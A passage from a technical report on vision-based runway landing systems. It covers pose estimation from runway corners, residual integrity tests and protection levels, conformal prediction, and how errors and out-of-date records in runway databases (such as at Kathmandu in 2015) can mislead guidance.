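A PnP fit needs no separate correction for runway slope if each corner has its own elevation. If the builder gives all four corners the threshold's elevation and has the fit estimate the attitude, the fit will model the runway as level and produce the same error as an uncorrected formula.

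### Position relative to the runway and position on the Earth

Both methods first give the aircraft's position relative to the runway. That position stays correct even if the whole runway is shifted in the database, because Daedalean's conversion doesn't use the runway's coordinates and a PnP fit shifts the aircraft's estimated position by the same amount as the runway corners.

To get latitude and longitude, the software has to combine the relative position with the runway's published coordinates and bearing, and any error in those carries over:

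| Database error | Position relative to the runway | Position on the Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Whole runway 5 m too far east | No change | 5 m too far east |
| Whole runway 5 m too high | No change | Altitude 5 m too high |
| Bearing wrong by 0.04° | No change | 2.6 m sideways at 3,704 m |
| Width 5% too small, six-parameter method | 185 m too close at 3,704 m | The same 185 m error |

If a PnP fit takes its heading from inertial sensors, the software needs the runway's bearing to relate that heading to the runway. A 0.04° error in the bearing then shifts even the relative position sideways by about 3 m at a distance of 3,704 m.

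Landing by GNSS, by contrast, is vulnerable to errors in the runway's published position. The receiver gives the aircraft's position on the Earth, and the software subtracts the published position of the runway. If the published position is 5 m off to one side, an aircraft with a perfect receiver will land 5 m from the centre line. Balduzzi and colleagues mention the need for precise runway coordinates as a drawback of relying on GNSS.

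A camera system should therefore steer by the aircraft's position relative to the runway. It needs latitude and longitude only for tasks such as comparing its position estimate with GNSS or rejoining the planned route after an abandoned landing. For those tasks, it should add the uncertainty of the runway's coordinates to that of its own estimate.

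## Testing detected corners against the published runway shape

Four detected corners give eight image coordinates, two more than a PnP fit needs to determine the camera's six pose parameters, so the fit can also be used to check the corners against the published runway shape. If even the best-fitting pose leaves the corners several pixels from where the published runway should appear, either a corner or the runway data is wrong.

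GNSS receivers already use spare measurements this way. In receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), a receiver that picks up more satellites than it needs checks whether their signals agree on one position. The aviation community has known about RAIM since the late 1980s, but it supports only lateral navigation, according to the *ARAIM milestone 2 report*. Vertical guidance is more demanding because the effect of an undetected error is "hazardous" rather than "major". In August 2025, Valentin and colleagues, from Stanford and Airbus's Acubed, adapted RAIM to runway corners.

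### How the residual test works

The test needs the detected corners, the published runway coordinates and the network's own estimate of its error at each corner, σ:

1. The software fits a pose to the corners, giving less weight to those with a large σ.
2. It projects the published corners into the image from that pose.
3. It subtracts the projected coordinates from the detected ones and divides each difference by its σ.
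4. It squares the eight results, adds them up and rejects the detection if the sum is above a threshold.

S = sum of (detected − projected)² / σ²

A coordinate that is 1.5 pixels off adds 9 to S if its σ is 0.5 pixels, and 2.25 if its σ is 1 pixel.

If the errors are independent and normally distributed, and σ is right, S follows a chi-squared distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of measurements minus the number of unknowns. Four corners give eight measurements and the pose has six unknowns, so there are two degrees of freedom. The probability that noise alone produces a sum above S is then exp(−S/2), so accepting one false alarm in 1,000 gives a threshold of −2 ln 0.001 = 13.8. If inertial sensors supply the attitude, three unknowns remain, which leaves five degrees of freedom and a threshold of 20.5.

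The decision rule in the 2025 paper appears to be inverted. It rejects a detection if the height of the chi-squared curve at S is above the threshold. With two degrees of freedom the curve is highest at zero, so this rule would reject the best fits and accept the worst. A builder should follow the later paper by Bruvik and colleagues, which rejects a detection when the residual is too large. RunwayLib's *Integrity Check*, the documentation for Valentin's code, also applies the test in the correct direction and suggests rejecting a detection when the probability of so large a sum falls below, say, 5%.

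A 5% limit is fine for a demonstration but would reject one good image in 20. Even one in 1,000 may be too many. The errors of Daedalean's network took about three seconds to become independent, so the last 15 seconds of an approach would contain about five independent tests. At one false alarm per 1,000 tests, that gives a 0.5% chance of at least one false alarm. *Vision-Integrated Systems for Safety-Critical Aviation Applications*, by Thys, Macabiau and colleagues, gives a limit of 1 in 10,000 for losing navigation during the last 15 seconds of a Category I approach (the least demanding kind of precision approach). It allows far more interruptions when the camera is only a backup for GNSS. Bruvik and colleagues use one false alarm in 100,000, which raises the threshold to 23.0.

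With only four corners and no attitude from another source, the software cannot tell which corner caused a rejection, because some pose will generally fit any three of them exactly. It has to discard the whole image. More keypoints would help. RunwayLib also accepts the runway's edge lines, and in its example two lines raise the degrees of freedom from two to eight. But those lines are drawn through the same four corners, so they add no new evidence. The example also seems to count three measurements per line, although a line in an image has only two independent parameters. Counting two would give six degrees of freedom and lower the one-in-1,000 threshold from 26.1 to 22.5.

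### Results on runway images

Valentin and colleagues trained their networks on 10,093 images from the LARD collection and validated them on 1,261. In place of a detection stage, they cropped each image to a 224-by-224-pixel square around the runway. For each corner, the network produces a coarse map of where the corner might be and takes the weighted average position, which can fall between pixels.

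With this design, three standard image networks had mean errors of 0.80, 0.65 and 0.50 pixels. With a conventional final stage, their errors were 1.46, 2.50 and 10.59 pixels. All the models ran at 30 to 60 images a second on a laptop. The team split the images at random, so pictures of one runway could be in both sets, and the figures don't show how the networks would do at an airport they weren't trained on.

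The remaining results are for the smallest of the three networks. Its typical σ was about 1 pixel, close to its actual error. On the validation images, S closely followed the theoretical chi-squared curve.

To test fault detection, the team started from an image in which the network had placed the far end of the runway 184 m too near. They imitated this mistake across the validation set by moving the known far corners 184 m and leaving the detections as they were. The faulty cases separated clearly from the normal ones. The paper plots this separation but gives no rates for missed faults or false alarms.

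The team moved the published coordinates rather than the detections, so the experiment also simulates a database with the wrong runway length. It therefore provides indirect evidence that the test can catch some map errors.

The result won't hold for every camera and distance. In the example camera at 3,704 m (2 nautical miles) from the threshold, misplacing the runway's far end by 184 m moves the far corners by only 0.8 pixels. An aircraft 16 m closer and 9 m lower, with its nose 0.12° higher, accounts for almost all of that shift, although Valentin and colleagues argue that no plausible pose can fit such an error. With a σ of 1 pixel, the error adds about 0.01 to S. LARD's original images are about 3,000 pixels wide, which makes the error easier to detect, but the paper doesn't break the result down by distance or runway length.

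### When the network's σ is wrong

The test is reliable only if σ is accurate. In validation, the network was slightly overconfident, and Valentin and colleagues suggest increasing every σ by about 20% for safety-critical use. Without this correction, S is 1.44 times too large on average, and a threshold meant to give one false alarm in 1,000 gives one in about 120.

Too large a σ causes the opposite problem, because real faults then look like noise. The 2025 paper recommends slight underconfidence, meaning a slightly larger σ, on the grounds that it keeps the test sensitive despite causing more false alarms. This is confusing, because the paper also explains that a larger σ makes the test less sensitive and reduces false alarms. The case for a larger σ is that it gives a more realistic estimate of the pose error.

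The errors may also not follow a normal distribution. In *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues (2026) add error estimates to keypoint networks that are already trained. They found heavy-tailed errors, meaning that large errors were more common than a normal distribution predicts. They measured this mainly on photographs of people, where networks confuse left and right legs, so the errors for runway corners may be closer to normal. Valentin and colleagues found that the normal distribution fitted their runway data well. But 1,261 images provide little evidence about the once-in-100,000 errors that the thresholds depend on.

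The assumption that errors at different corners are independent is weaker still. In an earlier paper, Valentin and colleagues reported that these errors were sometimes correlated in real sensor data. In simulations with a correlation of 0.7, calculations that ignored the correlation underestimated the uncertainty in the pose. Correlated errors are worse for the residual test than noisy ones, because errors that move all the corners together look like a change of pose.

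### Errors that another pose explains

A pose fit absorbs any error that looks like a movement of the aircraft, so only the remaining error adds to S. The next table shows how much several errors would add to S for the example camera at 3,704 m, if σ is 1 pixel. Random noise adds another 2 on average when the attitude is unknown, and 5 when it is known.

| Error | Added to S, attitude unknown (threshold 13.8) | Added to S, attitude known (threshold 20.5) | Position error, attitude unknown |
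|---|---|---|---|
| One near corner 5 pixels too far out | 0.8 | 13 | 1,130 m too close |
| All four corners 5 pixels to one side | 0 | 8 | None, but heading wrong by 0.3° |
| Both near corners 115 m beyond the threshold | Less than 0.01 | 0.1 | 100 m too far away |
| Far end 184 m too near | 0.01 | 0.2 | 16 m too close |
| Database width 5% too small | 0.01 | 0.2 | About 200 m too close |
| Database width and length both 5% too small | 0 | 0 | 185 m too close |
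| Whole runway shifted in the database | 0 | 0 | None relative to the runway |
| Parallel runway of the same size, 200 m away | 0 | 0 | 200 m to one side of the intended runway |

None of these errors would normally trigger a rejection. In the top row, the near corner is off by almost half the runway's width, and the aircraft's calculated position is wrong by more than a kilometre. The fit still looks excellent because the calculated distance comes mostly from the width of the near end, and hardly anything else in the image conflicts with it.

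The near corners detected 115 m beyond the threshold result from the tree-line mistake described earlier. Both corners shift along the runway's edges, so the outline still looks like a runway seen from a little further away.

More precise measurements make some of these errors detectable. S grows with the inverse square of σ, so reducing σ from 1 pixel to 0.2 multiplies every entry by 25. With the attitude unknown, the misplaced near corner then adds about 19 to S, which is enough for a rejection. The entries for the tree line, the far end and the 5% width error stay below their thresholds, as they would with a σ of 1 pixel and the much longer focal length that Bruvik and colleagues simulated.

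Supplying the attitude from inertial sensors makes the test more sensitive to most of these errors, but the attitude has its own errors. If σ is 0.2 pixels, a heading error of only 0.1° adds 18 to S, which would cause frequent false alarms. The calculation should therefore include the attitude's uncertainty. The camera can also turn on its bracket, and a turn of 0.3° moves all four corners 5 pixels sideways. If σ is 1 pixel, the known-attitude test would usually pass a result that places the aircraft 25 m to one side of its true position.

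The errors in the last three rows of the table add exactly zero, and a better camera or network would not change that. A runway that is 5% smaller in every dimension looks identical from 5% closer. A runway in the wrong place still has the right shape, as does an identical runway next to the intended one. Detecting these errors requires information from outside the image, such as a GNSS position.

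### How well the test can check length against width

A wrong ratio of length to width is different, because it does change the runway's shape. If the camera looks along the runway, the ratio follows from the widths of the two ends in pixels:

length / width = focal length × (1 / far width − 1 / near width)

From 3,704 m away, the near end of the example runway is 10.78 pixels wide and the far end is 5.95. The formula gives a length-to-width ratio of 887 × (1/5.95 − 1/10.78), or about 67, which matches 3,000 m divided by 45 m. If the network measures the far end one pixel too wide, the ratio drops to 45. With errors of that size, the test can detect only gross mistakes in the database.

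When the attitude is unknown, the image rows of the corners hardly matter, because a change in height and pitch can match any two rows. The test therefore mainly compares the widths of the runway's two ends in the image, and also how those ends tilt.

The two runways at Vero Beach show what this means in practice. The length of runway 12L is 46 times its width, and that of 12R is 70 times. Suppose the example camera detects 12R from 1,852 m (1 nautical mile) while the software tests the corners against the record for 12L:

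| σ | Added to S, attitude unknown (threshold 13.8) | Added to S, attitude known (threshold 20.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 1.1 | 20 |
| 0.5 pixels | 4.4 | 80 |
| 0.2 pixels | 27 | 500 |

A shape test can therefore distinguish these two runways at a distance of 1 nautical mile, but only if the attitude is known or the corners are detected very precisely. Many parallel runways are more similar in shape than these two.

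A builder can measure such limits in simulation before flying. The simulator by Zhu and colleagues can change the stored runway without changing the rendered scene, which they call a map prior fault. They note that existing runway image collections, including LARD, lack controlled faults of this kind. With the simulator, a builder could try width errors of 1%, 2%, 5% and so on, and record the smallest error the test rejects at each distance.

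### Protection levels

A detection can pass the test and still give a badly wrong pose, so the system must also estimate how large the error could be. Bruvik and colleagues (August 2026) do this by calculating a protection level for each of the six parts of the pose. If a protection level exceeds the alert limit for the operation, the system declares itself unavailable and the aircraft has to navigate by other means. The protection level is meant to prevent hazardous misleading information, which is an error that exceeds the alert limit without triggering an alarm.

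Such a bound is impossible without some assumption about the faults. If all four corners could be wrong in any way at once, they could match any pose perfectly and the protection level would be infinite. Bruvik and colleagues therefore list the possible faults as hypotheses: no corner is faulty, the near left corner alone is faulty, and so on. The healthy corners have to be sufficient to determine the pose, which limits how many faults the calculation can cover:

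faulty keypoints ≤ keypoints − unknowns / 2

With four corners and six unknowns, this allows one faulty corner. With the attitude known, it allows two.

For each part of the pose, the protection level is then:

protection level = g × λ + k × σ_pose

The last term covers ordinary noise. σ_pose is the standard deviation of that part of the pose, and k is the number of standard deviations needed to make a larger error sufficiently unlikely. The other term covers a fault that the test misses. λ is the residual left by the largest such fault, and g is the pose error that can go undetected per unit of residual. For each hypothesis, the software calculates g using the direction of corner error that moves the pose most per unit of residual. It then uses the largest g.

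An integrity-risk budget determines k and λ. In the case study, Bruvik and colleagues allow a total risk of 1 in 100,000 and split it equally between noise and faults, so each gets 5 in a million. The noise half gives a k of about 4.6. For the fault half, they assume that each corner has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being faulty, so the chance that one of the four is faulty is about 4 in 10,000. The test can therefore miss about 1.2% of such faults and stay within the budget (5 in a million divided by 4 in 10,000). With the detection threshold at 23.0, this gives a λ of about 7.0.

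The budget is looser than aviation would require. Thys and colleagues derive a limit of 3.5 in 10 million per approach for a Category I navigation system, which is almost 30 times stricter. Tightening the budget that far would raise k and λ, and so the protection levels, by only about 16%.

The assumed fault rate matters much more. Bruvik and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured this rate for neural networks, whereas decades of monitoring support the figures for satellites. If each corner failed once in 100 images, two or more would fail together about 6 times in 10,000, which is 60 times the budget. With four corners and an unknown attitude, no protection level, however large, could then meet the budget. The assumption that corners fail independently is also doubtful, because a row of trees or a patch of fog is likely to affect both near corners at once. Thys and colleagues cite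 the shortage of statistics on vision faults as one reason GNSS methods fit cameras imperfectly.

### The runway case study

The simulated camera has 4,000 by 3,000 pixels, with noise of 1 pixel in every corner coordinate. On a 3° approach with four corners and an unknown attitude, the distance bound is over 700 m at 2 km. Sideways and height protection levels range from 24 to 52 m. Pitch is bounded to within half a degree, but the bounds on roll and yaw exceed 4°.

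The paper doesn't compare these results with alert limits. For a GNSS-guided Category I approach, ICAO's limits are 40 m horizontally and between 10 and 35 m vertically. With a known attitude, the sideways and height figures of about 2.5 m and 6 m are within these limits. The distance figure of just under 140 m exceeds the horizontal limit, so a builder would have to argue for a separate, looser limit for errors along the approach, which do less harm than errors across it.

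Three things change the protection levels:

- **Noise.** The protection levels are proportional to the pixel noise, so halving it halves them.
- **Distance.** They shrink as the aircraft approaches, because the corners spread out in the image and each pixel corresponds to a smaller change of pose.
- **Number of keypoints.** With many keypoints, doubling the number cuts the noise term by about 29% and the fault term by about 41%. The gain from the first few extra points is larger, since four corners leave so little to test.

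At 1 km from the threshold, the distance figure fell to about 32 m with 20 keypoints, close to the result with 30. In that part of the study the camera was 150 m above the runway, an angle of 8.5°, so the figures may differ on a normal 3° approach. With five or more keypoints, the calculation can also cover two simultaneous faults when the attitude is unknown. Covering two faults makes the protection levels larger, but this increase shrinks with more keypoints.

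The example camera would do far worse, because its distance error at 3,704 m has a standard deviation of 465 m when the attitude is unknown. The noise term alone is then 4.6 × 465 m, or more than 2 km. A wide-angle camera of this resolution cannot give a useful protection level for distance at that range unless the network is much more accurate than 1 pixel.

Protection levels don't cover errors in the runway data. A wrong width that passes the residual test shifts the estimated pose but barely changes the protection level. Bruvik and colleagues also note that operational use would require a limit on the real network's fault rate and a check of its σ values. They have tested the method only in simulation and plan to try it on LARD images.

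### Conformal prediction, which needs no map

Conformal prediction also bounds detection errors, but it uses past errors instead of runway data. Engineers run a trained network on labelled calibration images, measure how far each side of the predicted box was from the true one, and enlarge future boxes by a margin that would have covered most of those errors. The enlarged box contains the whole runway with at least a chosen probability, whatever the error distribution.

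Zouzou and colleagues applied this to two YOLO detectors on LARD images, with a coverage target of 70%. The enlarged boxes contained the whole runway in 74% to 77% of cases, with margins averaging 7 to 12 pixels per side. Coverage exceeded the target because the method treats the four sides separately and allows each only a quarter of the permitted errors. The margins greatly improved the crops that the next stage depends on. On a 0-to-100 score that counts a detection only if the box covers the whole runway and fits it reasonably well, the original detectors scored about 1 and the enlarged boxes scored 53 to 57.

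A 70% target is far below what aviation requires. The formula that Zouzou and colleagues use would require about 400,000 calibration images for a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. The guarantee also holds only if the calibration images resemble those in flight, so it is weakest at unfamiliar airports. It is also an average over many images, whereas the residual test checks each image individually.

Known coordinates can extend the method from boxes to poses. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) describes a technique by Yang and Pavone that draws a region around each keypoint and finds the set of poses consistent with all the regions. This set contains the true pose with the same probability as the regions contain the true keypoints. For a runway, the keypoints' real-world coordinates would come from the database, so this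 version would be as vulnerable to a wrong width there as the residual test. Bruvik and colleagues add that an aviation safety case would need to divide a risk budget among specific faults and compare the result with an alert limit, and such methods do neither.

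## Finding and handling wrong or out-of-date runway data

The residual test cannot detect a record that puts the whole runway 26 m to one side, so the builder and the airline have to find such errors before the flight or by comparing many flights afterwards.

### A misplaced threshold at Kathmandu

On 4 March 2015, a Turkish Airlines A330 landed in fog at Kathmandu with its left main wheels on the grass, veered further left and suffered heavy damage. All 235 people on board got out, one of them slightly injured. Nepal's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Final report on the Investigation of Runway Excursion Accident of Turkish Airlines* (2015) sets out how the aircraft came to carry the wrong threshold coordinates:

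| Date in 2015 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 January | Nepal's aviation authority announces that the threshold of runway 02 will move 120 m north on 5 February. The new coordinates are in whole arc-seconds, and the point they give is about 26 m left of the centre line. |
| 29 January | A corrected announcement repeats the same coordinates. |
| 4 February | The authority cancels the move, after the suppliers' cut-off for the next database. They load the new threshold anyway. |
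| 2 March | A Turkish Airlines crew reports that the instruments showed perfect alignment while the aircraft was really too high and left of the runway. The airline does not process the report in time. |
| 4 March | The accident aircraft flies the same approach in fog. |

The autopilot stayed on until 14 feet above the ground. The main landing gears touched down 21.6 m and 32.1 m left of the centre line, so the middle of the aircraft was about 27 m left, almost exactly in line with the false threshold.

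The commission blamed the crew's decision to descend below the minimum height without seeing the runway. It did not list the database among the contributing factors, though training slides in ICAO's *Lessons Learned Runway Excursion Accident of Turkish Airlines TC-JOC* do. The commission argued that pilots who could see the runway would have steered back onto it, as earlier crews presumably had for a month. That is fair to the crew, but it also means that those earlier flights were protected from the error only by pilots looking out of the window, a job that a camera landing system partly takes over.

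The commission pointed to the low resolution of the new coordinates, but rounding to the nearest arc-second can move a point on this runway sideways by only about 18 m. The point 120 m up the centre line has a longitude ending in about 13.8 seconds, and the authority published 13, so somebody probably dropped the fraction instead of rounding it. Rounding to 14 would have put the point within a metre or two of the centre line.

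### Records that were never right

Other errors of this type are easiest to find in open and simulator data, because users post them publicly. The posts show what can go wrong, but not how often it does in certified data.

In April 2026, an OurAirports user compared the site's coordinates for a runway at Tokyo Haneda with Japan's official ones. *Tokyo Haneda International Airport problem report #27868* (alex_kok, 2026) says the threshold of runway 16L was about 40 m too far east and the opposite end, 34R, was off by 200 to 300 m. But the coordinates in the post give an error of about 370 m for 34R, nearly all of it along the runway. OurAirports' coordinates make the runway about 2,970 m long, compared with 3,360 m from the official ones, so the record may predate an extension.

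Coordinates may also be in the wrong datum, the reference frame in which latitude and longitude are measured. In some countries the old national frame differs from WGS84 by 100 m or more. A datum error moves every point at an airport by about the same amount in the same direction. The forum thread *Bad CIFP data* describes a similar shift in a flight simulator's navigation file, where all four runway coordinates at the Czech airfield LKSN were 10 to 17 m too far south. Nobody in the thread gave a cause, so a datum error is only one possible explanation.

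The same user found that the coordinates listed for runway 02R/20L at the Brazilian airfield SBGP belonged to the parallel runway, 02L/20R. A camera system using that record to find 02R/20L would look at 02L/20R instead and detect a real runway there.

Some mismatches come from different definitions. On the same forum, in *Airports database*, Dave kept getting differences of 5 to 10 m when he aligned runway coordinates with a visual model. He could not tell whether the threshold point was at the front, middle or back of the painted line. The answer was that the markings lie inside the threshold. A builder faces the same question when labelling training images, since a network that learns to find the first painted stripe will place the threshold slightly too far along the runway.

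A wrong width, as at Vero Beach, is harder to spot than any of these errors because the runway still appears in the right place on a map.

### Runways that have changed

A correct record goes out of date when the airport changes. Honeywell's ground proximity warning system (EGPWS) warns pilots when they get dangerously close to terrain, or to ground where its database has no runway. A related function calls out runway names and remaining distances. Honeywell tells operators which runways have changed since the last database, and these notices show many of the ways a record can go out of date. The examples below come from Honeywell's *Runway Alerts* (2020) and *Runway Alerts* (2024).

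| Change | Example | Year of notice |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Brisbane 14/32, permanently | 2020 |
| Renumbered | Luton 08/26 became 07/25 | 2020 |
| Threshold moved | Auckland 23L, by 1,099 m during construction | 2020 |
| Lengthened | Montreal 24L, by 87 m | 2024 |
| Shortened | Ajaccio 02/20, by 108 m | 2024 |
| Replaced by a parallel runway | Xi'an 05L/23R | 2024 |
| Whole airport replaced | Ankang, where the new airport kept the old one's code | 2020 |

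Renumbering is common because runway numbers are based on magnetic headings, which change as the Earth's magnetic field drifts. Renumbering does not move the runway, so a camera system only has trouble if it searches for the runway by name.

The Montreal extension is harder to handle because the new pavement is before the landing threshold, which did not move. A network that locates the threshold by finding the end of the pavement would put it 87 m too close to the aircraft.

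Xi'an is the most dangerous example for camera-based detection. The airport closed runway 05L/23R for maintenance and opened a new one, also named 05L/23R, 603 m to the north. An aircraft with the old record would search for 05L at the closed runway, and the network would probably detect a runway there. The detected corners and the GNSS position would both agree with the old record. Every check described so far would pass unless the network had been trained to recognise closed-runway markings.

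A displaced threshold can also make the approach path in a database wrong without affecting what the camera detects. Lufthansa Systems' *Navigation Database Addendum* (2026) warned in February that the threshold of runway 12 at Bangoka, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, had been temporarily displaced by 750 m. The displacement came from a state supplement that had taken effect in January 2024, more than two years before the warning. The approaches in the database no longer led to the landing threshold, and crews were not to use the vertical guidance for those approaches. On the 3° example path, an aircraft aiming at the old threshold would reach the ground about 460 m before the new one.

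### Correcting a map against imagery

Bougacha and colleagues had to correct their open database of runway corners before labelling images for LARD 2.0, because its coordinates were usually a few metres off. They also found that coordinates matching one source of imagery often failed to match another, because satellite images are not perfectly aligned with the ground, providers use different ground heights, and flight simulators simplify the geometry.

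Reading the corners directly from each tool was not practical. In a virtual globe, a runway is only part of a picture draped over the terrain, with no coordinates attached. The simulators' internal data was inaccessible, poorly documented or not good enough. The team therefore used the same four steps for every source:

1. Place a virtual camera at a fixed height above the threshold, pointing straight down and aligned with the runway, and save the picture.
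2. Review the pictures by hand, and discard those where the runway or its threshold markings are not visible.
3. Find the two near corners automatically. The team marked the threshold stripes by hand in 500 pictures and trained a YOLO detector on them. Because the camera is aligned with the runway, the bottom corners of the detected box are also the runway's corners.
4. Calculate the latitude and longitude of each corner from its pixel position and the camera's known position. This is called back-projection.

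Anyone copying this method should check for two sources of error in the calculated runway width. Threshold stripes can stop a few metres short of the runway's edge, so a box drawn tightly around them would make the runway too narrow. The scale also depends on the camera's height above the ground. If that height is taken to be 500 m but the ground is 5 m lower than assumed, the calculated width is 1% too small. Bougacha and colleagues note that the first step needs a precise height above ground for the back-projection to work.

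The result was a separate corner database for each of the five sources, recording where that source displays the runway rather than where it is on the ground. If a satellite picture is shifted 5 m to the east, the corrected corners are too. This is right for labelling, because labels must match the pixels, but an aircraft that used those corners with GNSS would be 5 m out. Conversely, a team that tests its system in a simulator using official coordinates may see a disagreement of several metres and wrongly blame the network.

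Imagery is more useful for checking dimensions, since a shift of the whole picture does not change the runway's width.

### The 28-day cycle and its delays

States publish planned runway changes on a shared calendar, the AIRAC cycle. Changes take effect on fixed Thursdays 28 days apart, such as 26 November and 24 December 2026, so that pilots, controllers and databases switch together. According to ICAO's *Annex 15* (2018), states should send the information out at least 42 days before the effective date so that it arrives at least 28 days before. They must then leave it unchanged for at least 28 days after that date, unless the change is temporary. Airports have to start planning well before the 42-day deadline. Naviair, Denmark's air navigation provider, wants at least six months' coordination for changes with a fixed date, according to its *AIM tidsfrister 2025*.

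When a change is too sudden or too brief for the cycle, authorities issue a NOTAM, a short text notice for pilots and airlines. The Kathmandu cancellation was a NOTAM. The corrected announcement before it had given seven days' notice instead of 28.

How often a database changes depends on its contents. The avionics maker Universal Avionics publishes these intervals in its *Avionics Database Release Schedule*:

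| Database | Release interval | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 28 days | Available 14 days before it takes effect |
| Airport mapping | 28 days | Available about 7 days before it takes effect |
| Obstacles for terrain warnings | About 84 days | Four regular releases a year |
| Terrain for terrain warnings | As needed | Latest version dates from October 2014 |

Runway data can change a lot in one cycle. Universal Avionics' *TAWS Airport Database comparison between Cycle 2604 and 2605* (2026) lists about 300 added, deleted or changed entries for runway ends. It does not describe the changes. Many may be trivial, but some are not. At Charlotte, for example, runway 01L/19R replaced 18R/36L.

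A database released on a regular schedule can still contain old data. Honeywell released version 615 of its database on 10 June 2020 with data from the cycle that began on 26 March, although two newer cycles had begun since. Version 643, released in November 2024, had data only 20 days old.

Airlines then need time to load the new version. IATA's August 2022 risk assessment, *Enhanced Ground Proximity Warning System (EGPWS) Database Validity*, attributes delays to the state, the equipment maker and the airline. One large European airline typically needed a month to update all its aircraft of one type, while a smaller airline aimed for a week. Some newer aircraft can receive the data wirelessly, but on older ones a technician has to update a memory card in the cockpit. If an airline took a month to load version 615, its runway data would have been three and a half months old by the time it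 finished.

Mapping databases can also be wrong. On 13 April 2026, Jeppesen's *Airport Moving Map Alert* (2026) warned that the airport layout at Kathmandu was wrong in two consecutive cycles, the first effective 19 March. Jeppesen scheduled the correction for 14 May and referred users to NOTAMs and a chart until then. On 1 June it issued another alert because the status of Kathmandu's taxiways was wrong. Universal Avionics' *Notices and Alerts* lists 12 such mapping alerts between late April and early July 2026, covering 11 airports including Madrid and Chicago O'Hare. Most concern ground operations, so not all would affect a landing system.

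### Checks when loading a new database

Software can catch many of these errors by comparing values within each record and with neighbouring records. With accurate coordinates, the distance between the runway's ends should match the published length to within a few metres, after allowing for any displaced thresholds, and the bearing should match the published bearing to within about 0.05°. Coordinates given only to whole arc-seconds are too coarse for these checks, which is a good reason to reject them.

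| Check | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between ends against published length | The Haneda record, about 390 m short | Kathmandu, only about 2 m out |
| Bearing between ends against published true bearing | Kathmandu, about 0.5° out | A shift of the whole runway |
| Bearing against runway number | Two ends swapped, or a record for a crossing runway | Kathmandu, and any mix-up of parallel runways |
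| Left-to-right order of parallel runways | The swapped pair at SBGP | One wrong record with no neighbour to compare |
| Number of decimal places | Kathmandu, where they disappeared | A wrong value given to full precision |
| Comparison with the previous cycle | Any unexplained movement, including Kathmandu | An old error, or a real change that nobody entered |
| Comparison with a second supplier | One supplier's own mistakes | Kathmandu, where both had the same error |

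The last row shows why it is risky to rely on agreement between suppliers. The accident report found that Lido and Jeppesen charts for the next cycle both showed the wrong threshold because both companies had used the authority's announcement. Jeppesen says its alerts often result from late or incorrect government data.

Width still needs an independent measurement, because none of these comparisons would find an error in it. The software can flag unusual values, but it would miss a 45 m runway recorded as 30 m, because 30 m is also a normal width.

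Suppliers already run similar checks. NAVBLUE's *Omitted Notification Bulletin* (June 2026) listed data that the company had withheld while waiting for states to answer questions. For the Indian airport VEBU, the published runway length and displaced threshold were inconsistent, so NAVBLUE temporarily kept the earlier displacement of 51 m. At Woensdrecht in the Netherlands, the state had renamed runway 07 as 07R but had not updated the runway details in a data block used for satellite-guided approaches. NAVBLUE removed the affected guidance data.

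Keeping the old value is sensible for a supplier, but an up-to-date database can then still contain values the supplier doubts. These doubts can also last, as one query in the same bulletin, about an airway in Sudan, concerns an amendment from 2022. A camera system's loading process should therefore read these bulletins too, and block guidance to any runway whose position, width or threshold is in question.

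### Expiry dates and notices

The simplest expiry rule is to stop using runway data when its cycle ends. This is strict, because most runways do not change in a given month and an expired record is usually still right. A builder could instead use an expired record to set roughly where the detector looks, but not for guidance. Guidance could continue past the expiry date only if someone confirmed that the particular runway had not changed.

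A record may be wrong even if it hasn't expired, as the Kathmandu threshold was. Jeppesen's *Digital Aviation Incident Response* uses "current" to mean only "in effect" when it explains that cycle 2211 stayed effective until the next one began on 1 December. An airline can use that date to choose the right edition, but a NOTAM may have superseded any entry in it.

Databases on the same aircraft should also come from the same update cycle. If the navigation database lists Charlotte's runway as 01L and the mapping database still lists it as 36L, a search by name finds nothing. At Xi'an, a similar mismatch would make the search return the wrong runway. The software should therefore match runways by coordinates as well as by name, and withhold guidance if the coordinates in the two databases differ by more than a few metres.

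Notices are harder to handle because they are written for human readers. IATA considers them a weak safeguard, since crews receive so many that they can miss the important ones. Even when everyone reads a notice, the database may not be updated. Before the Kathmandu accident, the airline had briefed the crew that the threshold move was cancelled, but nobody had removed the new threshold from the aircraft's database.

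It is safest to let a NOTAM block a runway but not edit its data. If a NOTAM mentions a closure, a moved threshold, new markings or construction on the runway, ground staff can add that runway to a short list sent to the aircraft before departure, and the system then withholds guidance there. An airline that wants to keep using the runway could enter the new values by hand, but these values would need the same checks as a new database and confirmation by a second person.

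### Finding map errors across many flights

The crew report of 2 March contained the evidence needed to prevent the Kathmandu accident, but prevention depended on pilots noticing the offset and somebody reading the report. A camera system can measure the same offset on every approach.

A single approach may not be enough to reveal an error in the map. In the example camera, a 26 m error moves the predicted threshold by 6 pixels at 3,704 m and by 41 pixels at 556 m. Both shifts are inside the 99.9% gates calculated earlier, which have radii of 30 and 66 pixels, so the system would accept the detection and raise no alarm. It should therefore log the difference between camera and map on every approach, including those where it accepts the detection.

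Averaging makes small errors visible. If each approach measures the sideways offset with a standard deviation σ, and the map is wrong by b, then the number of approaches needed for the average to stand four standard deviations clear of zero is:

n = (4σ / b)²

At 556 m, the combined attitude and position error of 18 pixels corresponds to a sideways error of about 11 m. With that much error, it would take three or four approaches to confirm the Kathmandu error and about 80 to confirm an error of 5 m. A small airport could take months to receive 80 approaches by aircraft with the right equipment.

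The formula assumes that errors differ from one flight to the next. A camera that has turned on its bracket gives the same error every time, so the log needs to cover several aircraft. The pattern of the disagreement then helps to identify the cause:

| Cause | Difference between the camera's position and the position from GNSS and the map |
|---|---|
| Whole runway shifted in the map | The same number of metres at every distance, and on the opposite side when landing from the other end |
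| Wrong width | Distance and height wrong by the same percentage throughout the approach |
| Wrong height reference | Height wrong by the same number of metres throughout |
| Wrong bearing | Sideways difference that grows with distance from the runway |
| Camera turned on its bracket, attitude taken from inertial sensors | Also grows with distance, but follows one aircraft from airport to airport |

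A disagreement between the camera and the database is very likely a data error if it begins on several aircraft at once when a new database cycle takes effect. The Kathmandu error, for example, entered the databases on 5 February, so camera logs would have shown an offset from that day.

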